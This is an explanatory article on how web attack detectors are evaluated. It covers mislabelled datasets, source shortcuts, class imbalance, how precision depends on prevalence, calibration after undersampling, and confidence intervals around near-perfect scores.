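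Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin checked SR-BH independently and estimate that 13.8 percent of it is mislabelled. That would be about 125,000 requests, more than twice Osama and colleagues' count. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin's detectors, which train only on normal requests, missed 24 and 15 percent of attacks, and tuning didn't help. When they mapped the models' scores for how unusual each part of a missed request was, well-known attack text scored as ordinary. The same text appeared in many training requests labelled normal.

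After Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin relabelled the matching requests and retrained, the miss rates fell to 3 and 2 percent. In this case the wrong labels had lowered the scores, because similar attacks were labelled correctly in the test set. The new miss rates are probably somewhat too low, since they chose which patterns to relabel by studying attacks missed in the test set. They also checked only a subset by hand and acknowledge that some benign requests may now be labelled as attacks.

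Some SR-BH categories may be impossible to judge from a request alone. Osama and colleagues found that its password-guessing attempts look just like normal logins. Yet XGBoost's macro-averaged F1 on the original labels was 96.77 percent. If that average covers all thirteen attack categories and normal traffic, no category's F1 can be below about 55 percent. In that case, something in the data must have distinguished password guessing from normal logins, perhaps a repeated user name or near-duplicates of the training requests.

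### The comparison with the OWASP rules

Osama and colleagues then compared XGBoost with the OWASP Core Rule Set on a held-out part of their own augmented dataset. That dataset contains attacks generated with Burp Suite, a security testing program.

| Attack type | Test samples | Blocked by the OWASP rules | Blocked by XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 29,217 | 32.35% | 99.96% |
| Operating-system command injection | 7,223 | 13.66% | 99.97% |
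| Path traversal (reaching files outside the public folders) | 3,544 | 42.83% | 98.00% |
| XSS | 579 | 13.3% | 99.48% |
| Code injection | 240 | 67.5% | 96.25% |
| All eight types, weighted by sample count | 42,230 | 30.1% | 99.8% |

The gap is huge, but only XGBoost had trained on data from the same collection. The comparison also leaves out benign requests, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100 percent, and the results can't show which system would be better for a site. The rules' low score on SQL injection is also odd, because ModSecurity originally tagged the attacks in SR-BH. Different rules or settings may explain the low score, or the added attacks may be much harder for rules to detect.

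Osama and colleagues also filtered their test data. Unfiltered Burp Suite traffic had lowered XGBoost's accuracy to 95.09 percent, and accuracy rose to 99.59 percent after they used a language model to discard attacks the model couldn't confirm as malicious. Cleaner training data may have helped, but the filter also removed doubtful cases from the test. Arp, Quiring and colleagues, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), warn against removing uncertain examples from test data, because a working system can't skip them.

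### Benign and malicious examples from different sources

Attacks are easiest to find in exploit archives, and benign requests in the traffic of ordinary sites. When a dataset combines the two, any feature that differs between the sources, such as length, character encoding or the names of form fields, also distinguishes the classes. A detector can then score well by recognising where a request came from.

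Arp and colleagues measured this with Android apps. They trained two existing malware detectors on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with the same benign apps and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play.

| Detector | Measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
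| DREBIN | Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS | Recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |

DREBIN, an Android malware detector, missed over four times as much malware when the benign and malicious apps came from the same sources, although its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. One of its five strongest indicators that an app was benign was the web address of Google Play.

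Web attack researchers mix sources too. Musoke and colleagues review one study that added normal SQL queries to balance its dataset, and another that drew on vulnerability databases, an exploit archive and samples of HTTP traffic. Osama and colleagues took extra benign requests from sites such as Amazon and Facebook, and extra attacks from Burp Suite scans.

*Towards Trustworthy Web Attack Detection* (2024) took its attacks from a Chinese data competition, BDCI, whose data had six attack types, and its normal requests from CSIC 2010. The 6,000 normal requests were all for the same Spanish-language shop. The paper's detector reached 98.32 percent accuracy on this mixture and 91.74 percent on a sample of SR-BH, where attacks and normal requests came from the same server. All the other models tested also did better on the mixture.

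A source shortcut would produce this pattern, but so could other things. The detectors had to classify attacks by type, and SR-BH's types may be easier to confuse. The paper doesn't test for a shortcut or report separate scores for distinguishing attacks from normal requests.

One of its worked examples does suggest a problem. All six component models classify a request as SQL injection, which matches the label, but the request looks like a monitoring dashboard's routine database query for average process counts. Normal requests to a shop are unlikely to include anything similar, so the model gets little training on harmless SQL.

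One check is to train a classifier to tell apart benign requests from two sources. If it succeeds easily, a detector could be using the same differences. Arp and colleagues also recommend methods that show which features drove a decision, as they did with the Google Play address. A stronger test is to collect both classes from the same sites and measure how far recall falls.

### A few tools, or a single target

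A dataset that comes from one place can be narrow. Attack tools fill in templates, so a detector may learn the patterns in a tool's requests, just as it can learn what normal traffic looks like for the single online shop in CSIC 2010.

Arp and colleagues found an extreme case in a 119-minute recording of traffic on a small network of PCs and household devices. During the recording, a simulated infection spreads through the network by Mirai, a program that takes over such devices. They compared Kitsune, a detector built from many neural networks, with a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows. With false alarms held to 0.1 percent, the rule caught 99.6 percent of malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2 percent. The attack caused an obvious jump in traffic, and all benign activity seemed to stop when it began. A real infection would probably be far less conspicuous, so we can't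 tell from this recording whether a complex detector is worth having.

In another experiment, Arp and colleagues tested two programs that identified who wrote each solution in a programming contest. Many entrants had pasted their own template into every solution. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, accuracy dropped by 48 percent. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy dropped by only 6 or 7 percent. The programs could learn real differences in style, but they could score well without doing so while the templates were there.

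The equivalent test for web attacks would exclude all data from one tool or application during training, then test the detector on that data. Osama and colleagues acknowledge that their system works best when it trains and runs on similar web software, and that other software may need separate models or further training.

### What the response adds

A request can look like an attack and fail, or look harmless and expose a database. An error message, a status code or an unusual delay in the server's reply may help tell which happened.

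Yu and colleagues built their request-response dataset with a honeypot, a decoy system that receives attacks without putting real data at risk. One AI agent generated benign requests and six kinds of SQL injection, another ran them against copies of databases, and a third paired each request with its response and labelled the pair. The researchers then trained small neural networks on the full pairs and on the payloads alone. Both versions came from the same traffic, so any difference in accuracy should come from the added context.

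With the responses included, a convolutional network improved by 41.3 percent at telling attacks from benign requests and by 14.6 percent at naming the type of injection. A two-way recurrent network improved by 10.8 and 7.8 percent. The one exception was a simpler recurrent network, which did slightly worse with responses at telling attacks from benign requests. Yu and colleagues call the small models' accuracy "unsatisfactory" even with the extra context. They then trained small models to imitate a larger one, and the gain from responses on the seven-class task grew to as much as 53.1 percent.

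A gain of 41.3 percent means the convolutional network scored at most 71 percent on payloads alone, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. That is far below the usual scores on the Kaggle queries. The same request generator produced both classes, which may have removed some of the easy clues, but a weak model would also explain the low score.

The responses could introduce another shortcut. The labels record which technique the generator used, and in a staged system the databases may react to a given technique the same way each time. A response also arrives only after the server has processed the request, so a firewall could use it to hold back stolen data or raise an alarm, but not to stop a command that deletes something.

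### Tests on other datasets and live traffic

All of these faults can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector trained on and the data it later receives. Testing the detector on data from another source directly measures how much its performance drops.

For web requests, the evidence is mixed. *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* describes a classifier that was trained on normal requests to other web applications and then tested on two it hadn't seen, the CSIC 2010 shop and a site built with Drupal. It did worse than a version trained on each site's own traffic, but the researchers call the loss "not critical". Mereani and Howe's XSS detector also did well on test attacks from an archive that hadn't supplied its training attacks. Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad's classifier, however, did clearly worse on the competition's withheld test set than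 in cross-validation.

Results are much worse for detectors that use network flows instead of payloads. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor, then did the reverse. The two datasets have the same features and attack types but come from different network environments.

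| Training data | Test data | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 87.7% | 36.7% | 51.7% |
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 89.7% | 68.3% | 77.6% |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 99.6% | 23.5% | 38.1% |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 32.5% | 63.3% | 43.0% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 53.8% | 40.1% | 45.9% |

XGBoost's alarms on the 2018 data were almost always right, but it missed more than three quarters of the attacks. When the models trained on 2017 data classified attacks by type, none had an F1 above 40 percent.

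*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar test on two other network datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. Naive Bayes trained on UNSW-NB15 caught only 5.41 percent of the attacks in TON_IoT. The random forest, the best model within a single dataset, also performed much worse on the other dataset, whichever one it was trained on. Part of this comes from the set-up, because the models could use only the seven features the datasets had in common. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites earlier work on industrial devices in which macro-averaged F1 fell by up to 30 points between datasets. It suggests that models may use the port number, which identifies a service on a machine, as a shortcut.

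These figures shouldn't be applied directly to payload detectors, because traffic volumes and port numbers depend on the network, while SQL grammar is much the same on every site. Even so, a cross-dataset test on the common SQL injection files would be easy to run.

Such a test needs files that don't overlap. Musoke and colleagues' review mentions a 2022 study of 11,332 malicious and 19,588 legitimate inputs, or 30,920 in total. The Kaggle set contains one fewer, so the two may well be the same file. If so, training on one and testing on the other would mostly measure how well the model had memorized its training data.

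Live traffic is the most realistic test, but the hardest to score. *Learning from Limited Heterogeneous Training Data* (2023) describes RETSINA, a detector that ran on two of a company's web domains. It received copies of the requests that the company's firewall had let through and sent its results to security staff. Its starting models were more than six months old, but the researchers trained them further for each domain before use. The paper reports that RETSINA was effective in production. Staff could check its alerts, but nobody had a list of the attacks that both RETSINA and the firewall missed, so nobody could calculate its exact recall.

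### Closed worlds, and how common these faults are

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the general case against relying on fixed datasets in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on detecting network intrusions. In a closed world, the training examples cover every kind of case that the system will encounter. Machine learning is good at recognising cases similar to its training examples, they argue, but intrusion detection often requires finding attacks that nobody has seen before. Normal traffic also varies enormously, even within one network, and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. They therefore wanted researchers to explain why a detector works and where it fails, in addition to reporting its score.

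Sommer and Paxson's argument applies most strongly to detectors that learn only normal traffic and flag whatever looks different. Detecting SQL injection with a classifier trained on examples of it is easier, and closer to spam filtering, which they considered a good use of machine learning. Even so, no dataset can include every harmless thing that people type into websites.

Twelve years later, Arp and colleagues repeated the appeal and reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common faults. Two reviewers assessed each paper, a third helped settle disputes, and unclear cases went in the paper's favour.

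| Fault | What goes wrong | Papers with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data doesn't represent real conditions | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that wouldn't be available in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | Accidental clues separate the classes | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test data | 10% |
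| Inappropriate baseline | The study lacks suitable simpler methods for comparison | 20% |
| Inappropriate measures | The scores don't suit the application | 33% |
| Base rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The study has no realistic test and doesn't discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The study ignores attacks on the detector itself | 17% |

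These percentages leave out papers that had partly dealt with a fault. Including them raises the figure for sampling bias to 90 percent and the figure for data snooping to 73 percent. Besides duplicates, data snooping includes calculating tf-idf weights on the whole dataset before splitting it, or training on later examples and testing on earlier ones. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults, and the papers discussed only 22 percent of the instances.

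Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors; 49 of 135 replied, and all accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the faults. The 30 papers cover topics such as malware and network intrusion, but none is specifically about web attack payloads, so the exact percentages may not apply to that field.

The 10 percent figure for wrong labels is probably too low, because the reviewers counted a fault only when it was clear from the papers and their published materials. Researchers found the errors in SR-BH only when they went back through the requests.

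## Class imbalance and undersampling: what they do to accuracy, precision and false alarms

Attacks make up 37 percent of the Kaggle queries and 42 percent of the requests in SR-BH. On a site with real customers, the share is usually far smaller, so the same detector would raise many more false alarms for each attack it catches. Researchers also change the ratio, often by discarding benign requests until the two classes are the same size. This can distort a published score, depending on which part of the data they change.

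### Four class ratios

A study of a web attack detector involves four class ratios, and they can all differ:

- In live traffic, the share of attacks (the prevalence) depends on the site and the hour. One automated scan can send thousands of malicious requests in a few minutes.
- In the raw dataset, the ratio depends on how researchers collected the data. The server behind SR-BH presumably had few ordinary visitors, which would explain why so many of its requests were attacks.
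- In the training set, researchers can use whatever ratio produces the best detector.
- In the test set, the ratio affects what some of the scores mean.

The raw dataset's ratio of attacks to normal traffic depends on how the dataset was made. Attacks make up 1.3 percent of the flows from CIC-IDS2017's web attack morning only because its makers ran a few short attacks alongside their simulated users, and longer attacks would have given a different figure. No single ratio describes live traffic either, and the rates of one attack per 1,000 requests and one per 10,000 are convenient illustrations rather than measurements.

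### Balancing the training set

Rare attacks can make training harder. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) explain in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* that algorithms that maximise overall accuracy tend to put everything in the larger class. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a classifier that labels every request benign is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, so training has little error left to correct.

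Undersampling discards examples of the larger class. With 1,000 attacks and 999,000 benign requests, a balanced training set keeps all the attacks and 1,000 benign requests. Oversampling adds examples to the smaller class, either by copying attacks or by interpolating between them, as SMOTE does. Class weights don't change the data, but make errors on attacks count for more during training. If attacks have a weight of 999 and benign requests a weight of 1, one missed attack counts as much as 999 false alarms.

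All three can be sound, because nobody uses the training set to measure the finished detector. If balancing makes the detector worse, an untouched test set will show it.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked out when undersampling should help a classifier rank examples correctly. It spreads out low probabilities, so that the classifier can tell them apart more easily, but it also leaves fewer examples to learn from, which makes the estimates noisier. Let p be the true probability that an example belongs to the smaller class, β the share of the larger class that training keeps, and ν and νs the variance of the classifier's estimates before and after undersampling. Undersampling improves the ranking around that example when

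β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(νs / ν)

The left side is close to 1/β when p is near 0 and falls to β when p is near 1. The right side is normally above 1. So undersampling helps most on examples that are probably benign and can hurt on those that are almost certainly attacks.

They tested this on simulated data in which 5 percent of examples were positive. Full balancing raised the correlation between the estimated and true rankings from 0.30 to 0.75 for the 89 percent of test points that met the condition, and from 0.75 to 0.78 for the rest. Milder undersampling, which left nine negatives for each positive, raised the correlation less for points that met the condition (0.34 to 0.47) and slightly lowered it for the rest (0.77 to 0.75). In practice nobody knows p, and the variances change with β, so they conclude that researchers have to try undersampling to find out whether it helps.

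Undersampling can also remove rare kinds of benign requests from the training data. Suppose 100 of the 999,000 benign requests are forum posts full of SQL. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, so the classifier will probably train without seeing one and may then flag such posts as attacks.

Oversampling before splitting the data puts copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets, which inflates recall just as near-duplicates do. SMOTE applied before the split causes a milder leak, because the test set can then contain blends of training attacks. Splitting first and oversampling only the training part avoids both problems. In cross-validation, that means oversampling again in each round, after setting the test part aside.

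### How precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a detector receives N requests, of which a share π are attacks. It has recall R and false positive rate F. There are πN attacks, and it flags πRN of them. There are (1 − π)N benign requests, and it flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are attacks, so N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues, 2025) reports three neural networks with a recall (R) of 100 percent and a false positive rate (F) of 0.33 percent on 902 benign and 901 malicious payloads. The false positive rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only three false alarms. At these rates, precision on a balanced test is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0033), or 99.7 percent. At one attack per 1,000 requests, precision drops to 0.001 /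 (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0033), or about 23 percent.

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a detector that never alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 99.7% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23.3% | 37.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

Every row uses the same detector. It raises about 3,300 false alarms per million benign requests whatever the prevalence, but the number of real attacks among the alarms falls as attacks become rarer, from about 1,000 at one attack per 1,000 requests to about 100 at one per 10,000.

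The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of an attack before the alarm, π / (1 − π), multiplied by R / F, which is about 303 here. Odds of 1 to 999 therefore become 303 to 999, so a little under one alarm in four is real.

The same formula works for published results on unbalanced data. The error counts for Musoke and colleagues' BERT-GNN detector on the Kaggle queries give a recall of 99.4 percent and a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. The detector's precision was 99.7 percent on the test set, where more than a third of the queries were attacks, but would be about 37 percent at one attack per 1,000 queries. It would be lower still if a real site's benign requests were harder to recognise than those in the Kaggle file.

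### What a balanced test set inflates

Randomly discarding benign requests from the test set raises precision, and with it F1, for any detector that produces false alarms. The smaller test set will on average produce fewer false alarms, while the number of attacks caught stays the same. The Matthews correlation coefficient also rises. For the XSS detectors, it would be 0.997 on a balanced test set and 0.48 at one attack per 1,000.

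Recall doesn't change, because the attacks are all still there. The false positive rate may vary from sample to sample, but it is right on average. The same is true of the ROC curve and its AUC, which depend only on recall and the false positive rate.

Balancing the classes can raise or lower accuracy. Accuracy equals πR + (1 − π)(1 − F), a weighted average of how often the detector is right about attacks and about benign requests. The XSS detectors are right slightly more often about attacks, so balancing raises their accuracy from 99.67 to 99.83 percent. A detector with a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent is right more often about benign requests, so balancing lowers its accuracy from 99.0 to 97.0 percent.

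Accuracy is nearly useless on heavily unbalanced data. If one in 1,000 samples is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9 percent accurate. The XSS detectors score lower, at 99.7 percent, even though they catch every attack in their test.

All of this assumes that the researchers discard benign requests at random. If they remove the ambiguous ones, the measured false positive rate will be too low, and no formula can recover the right value.

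Random undersampling can still hide rare sources of false alarms. Suppose 100,000 benign requests include 100 of a kind that the detector always flags. A random sample of 900 will miss all of them about 40 percent of the time, and the measured false positive rate will then be 0.1 percentage points too low. On a site with a million benign requests, that difference is 1,000 false alarms. Other samples will include two or three such requests and make the rate look too high. Averaging over many samples would give the right rate, but a study usually draws only one.

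Researchers can correct precision for undersampling if they know what share of the benign requests they kept. If they kept one in 100, each false alarm in the test stands for about 100 in the full data, so three false alarms should count as about 300. The corrected precision applies to the ratio of attacks to benign requests in the raw dataset. To estimate precision at any other ratio, they need the precision formula.

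### When a score of 90 percent means 1 percent

Undersampling the training set doesn't bias the test scores, but it changes how the classifier's output should be interpreted. Many classifiers estimate the probability that a request is an attack, and these estimates will be too high if attacks were far more common in training than they are in use.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out by how much. Suppose training keeps every attack and a random share β of the benign requests. A request with a true probability p of being an attack has a higher probability, ps, in the reduced data:

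ps = p / (p + β(1 − p))

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = βps / (βps − ps + 1)

With one attack per 1,000 requests and a fully balanced training set, β is 1/999. An output of 90 percent then corresponds to a true probability of an attack of 0.9 percent, and an output of 99.9 percent corresponds to 50 percent.

The correction doesn't change the order of the requests, so it doesn't affect the ROC curve. A researcher who sets the threshold by measuring recall and false alarms on data with the right class ratio doesn't need it. It matters when someone treats the output as a probability, for example to decide which alerts an analyst should investigate, or leaves the threshold on the uncorrected output at the customary 50 percent. In this example, that threshold flags any request with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being an attack.

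Class weights cause a similar distortion. Giving attacks a weight of w typically multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about w. SMOTE is harder to correct for because it adds synthetic attacks made by blending real ones. This changes the mix of examples within the attack class, which the formula assumes stays the same.

The formula also restores the probabilities only to those that fit the raw dataset's class ratio. If 37 percent of that dataset is attacks, the corrected probabilities will still be much too high for most live sites. A further adjustment multiplies the corrected odds by the odds of an attack in live traffic and divides them by the odds of an attack in the dataset.

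Another weakness, which Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) point out in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, is that the formula takes no account of the classifier's own errors. The usual alternative is to fit a second, simpler model that converts the classifier's outputs into probabilities, using data that still has the original ratio. Platt's scaling, a popular choice, assumes that

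log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ps

for two fitted constants b₀ and b₁. But rearranging Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' formula gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = log β + log(ps / (1 − ps))

The right side isn't linear in ps, so Platt's scaling can't fully correct even a classifier that has learned the undersampled data perfectly. It can work when the classifier pulls its estimates toward 50 percent in a particular way. Otherwise, Phelps and colleagues recommend using log(ps / (1 − ps)) as the input and fitting a flexible curve rather than a line.

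### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive result. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this idea to programs that search a computer system's logs for break-ins. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, both for people with a disease and for people without it. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

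Axelsson imagined a small organisation whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 2 records in 100,000 are signs of an intrusion. These numbers are assumptions, and Axelsson called for real measurements to replace them.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
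| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing almost a third of intrusions barely changes the share of alarms that are real, but a hundredfold increase in false alarms makes nearly all alarms false. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to avoid false alarms. At Axelsson's base rate, the XSS detectors' false positive rate of 0.33 percent would mean that about one alarm in 170 was real.

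The argument also depends on how people respond to alarms. Grouping every ten log records into one event gives 100,000 events a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones. One person could check 102 alarms in a day, but Axelsson expected that person to stop taking them seriously well before false alarms were that common. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so the evidence came from studies of people who monitor machinery, such as in power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms are false.

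Axelsson then compared published test results with a target of 70 percent detection at one false alarm per 100,000 events. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few, including the best in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, came close to the target. Axelsson questioned how well that result would carry over to real use, partly because the test attacks included new types while the background traffic stayed much the same.

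When a web application firewall blocks requests automatically, low precision matters less in itself because no analyst has to review the alerts. False alarms instead affect visitors, and how often they do so depends only on the false positive rate. If a visit involves 50 requests and the firewall blocks 0.33 percent of benign requests at random, 15 percent of visitors will have at least one request refused. Real errors probably cluster around particular forms or kinds of text, so most visitors would notice nothing and a few would be blocked repeatedly.

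### A test set that is 86 percent attacks

Leaving the test set at its original ratio doesn't guarantee a realistic result. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026) built a detector for Wazuh, a security information and event management (SIEM) program that gathers security events from many machines in one place. They recorded 46,454 events from a deliberately vulnerable online shop while a script simulated normal customers and several tools attacked it.

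Only 13.7 percent of the events were normal. The training set had 5,000 normal events and 1,250 of each of six attack types, produced by undersampling the most common attack type and oversampling the rarer ones with a variant of SMOTE. The data was split before resampling, so the test set kept the original proportions and contained no artificial events.

Attacks outnumber normal events by about six to one in this test set, yet the researchers call the result "an unbiased estimate of real-world performance". They also write that normal traffic vastly outnumbers attacks in real deployments. The test set's ratio mostly reflects how many requests the attack tools sent. More than half of all events belong to a category called sensitive data exposure, which the researchers describe as a side effect of the scanning tools.

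The detector missed 131 attacks and raised 12 false alarms on 9,232 test events. Twelve sounds like very few, but the test had only about 1,250 normal events, so the false positive rate is about 1 percent. A million normal events would produce roughly 10,000 false alarms. The share of flagged events that were attacks is 99.8 percent on the test set, and would be about 9 percent at one attack per 1,000 events. (The paper's lower figure for attack precision, 85.5 percent, appears to be an average over the separate classes.)

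The headline score is a macro-averaged F1 of 0.967, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for normal events. The normal class has the lower F1 on this test set because the 131 missed attacks make up almost a tenth of the events the detector labels normal. In live traffic with one attack per 1,000 events, the F1 would be above 0.99 for normal events but about 0.17 for attacks, and the average would fall to about 0.58.

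The false positive rate may be lower than it would be with real customers, because a script that browses products and fills a basket behaves more predictably than they do. Each attack tool also had its own internet address, and the detector's most useful features summarise the previous 30 events from the same address. Alboushy and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may have learned to recognise the addresses' histories instead of attacks in general, and they describe their scores as an upper bound.

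They also suggest that a future version could automatically add its most confident predictions to the training data, and they rightly say that the probabilities would need to be calibrated first. Attacks made up 60 percent of the training set. If the outputs were accurate for that mixture, an output of 99 percent would mean only about a 6 percent chance of an attack at a prevalence of one in 1,000.

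### When a balanced test is useful

Researchers have good reasons to use balanced test sets. At one attack per 1,000 requests, a test set of 10,000 requests would contain about ten attacks, and a single miss would lower recall by about ten percentage points. A balanced set of the same size would contain 5,000 attacks and give a much better estimate of recall. Labelling requests takes time, so it makes sense to spend a good share of it on the rare class.

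Accuracy is also more informative on a balanced test. It equals the average of recall and 1 − F, so a detector that never alarms gets 50 percent instead of 99.9 percent. If one detector has both a higher recall and a lower false positive rate than another, it scores higher at any class ratio, and a balanced test can show this.

Detectors are harder to compare when one has higher recall and the other has a lower false positive rate. For example, detector A might have a recall of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, while B has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. On a balanced test, A has the higher accuracy, at 99.3 percent compared with 97.5 percent for B. In a million requests that include 1,000 attacks, A catches 990 attacks and raises about 5,000 false alarms, while B catches 950 and raises about 100. Many site owners would accept 40 more missed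 attacks to avoid about 4,900 false alarms, though a bank might not. Balanced accuracy ranks A higher regardless of how much harm each kind of error does.

A better test set includes plenty of attacks and as many benign requests as the researchers can label, whatever the ratio. If the researchers report recall and the false positive rate separately, with the counts behind them, site owners can calculate precision for the proportion of attacks in their own traffic and choose between detectors.

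## Small test sets and the uncertainty behind a near-perfect score

A detector's score on a test set is an estimate, because another sample of requests from the same source would give a slightly different score. When a detector makes only a few mistakes on a test, its true error rate could easily be twice the measured one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes an informal search for psychology papers that reported such scores for language models. Fewer than half of those papers gave any measure of this uncertainty.

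### The exact interval and the rule of three

Suppose a detector wrongly flags each benign request with the same probability p, independently of the others. It will produce about pn false alarms in n benign requests, but the number x varies by chance. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range for p calculated from x, using a method that captures the true value in about 95 percent of samples.

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, excludes rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. Its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer errors would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more errors would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) gives the formulas, where B⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of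 a beta distribution:

lower = B⁻¹(0.025; x, n − x + 1)

upper = B⁻¹(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

If the detector makes no errors (x is 0), the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit has a simple formula. A detector with error rate p gets n requests right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. After 300 operations without the complication, its true rate could still be 1 percent.

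The rule of three gives a slightly smaller upper limit than the exact formula, which uses 2.5 percent instead of 5 and gives about 3.7/n. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the larger figure is a 97.5 percent limit, since the true rate can't be below zero. Either limit is fine if a study reports which one it used.

Many studies use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is the measured rate r plus or minus 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). It works badly near 0 and 100 percent, where web attack detectors score. If a detector makes no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved the detector perfect. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that such intervals captured the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 95 percent. They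 prefer the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the formula, or a Bayesian interval over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. For a security claim, though, an interval that is slightly too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

F1 needs another method because it isn't a simple proportion. A common choice is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test results and recalculates the score for each. But if the detector missed no attacks, none of the new samples will contain a miss either. Anglin fixes this by adding one invented example to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling.

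### Three false alarms in 902 requests

Pasini and colleagues' tests of XSS detectors show how wide the interval around a score can be. They started from Mereani and Howe's public payloads and used a checking program to remove those with doubtful labels. They then undersampled the benign class and set aside half of the attacks for a separate experiment. That left 2,884 benign and 2,883 malicious payloads for training, 721 of each for validation, and 902 benign and 901 malicious for testing.

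All three networks, each of a different kind, scored 99.67 percent precision and 100 percent recall. Each therefore caught all 901 attacks and raised three false alarms, since 901/904 is 99.67 percent. Two false alarms would have given 99.78 percent precision, and four would have given 99.56 percent.

With zero misses in 901 attacks, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 3/901, or about 0.33 percent. The exact interval for the false positive rate is 0.07 to 0.97 percent. (The Wald formula gives −0.04 to 0.71 percent, but a rate can't be negative.) At those exact bounds, a million benign requests would produce about 700 to 9,700 false alarms. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, precision would be between 9 and 59 percent, so the test isn't enough to tell whether most alarms would be real.

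Three networks got the same score on the same test set, which is weaker evidence than the same score on three separate test sets would be. If they flagged the same three benign payloads, each result adds little to the others.

The undersampling also made the interval wider than necessary. A balanced training set can help a classifier, but the benign payloads left out of training could still have gone into the test set. Four times as many benign test payloads would have roughly halved the width of the interval.

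Musoke and colleagues tested their stacked ensemble on a larger set, with 2,291 attacks and 3,893 benign queries from the Kaggle dataset. It missed six attacks and flagged six benign queries as attacks.

| Detector | Error | Count | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSS networks | Missed attacks | 0 of 901 | 0% | 0–0.33% (rule of three) |
| XSS networks | False alarms | 3 of 902 | 0.33% | 0.07–0.97% |
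| Stacked ensemble | Missed attacks | 6 of 2,291 | 0.26% | 0.10–0.57% |
| Stacked ensemble | False alarms | 6 of 3,893 | 0.15% | 0.06–0.34% |

The ensemble's precision at one attack per 1,000 requests could be from about 23 to 64 percent, even with more than four times as many benign examples.

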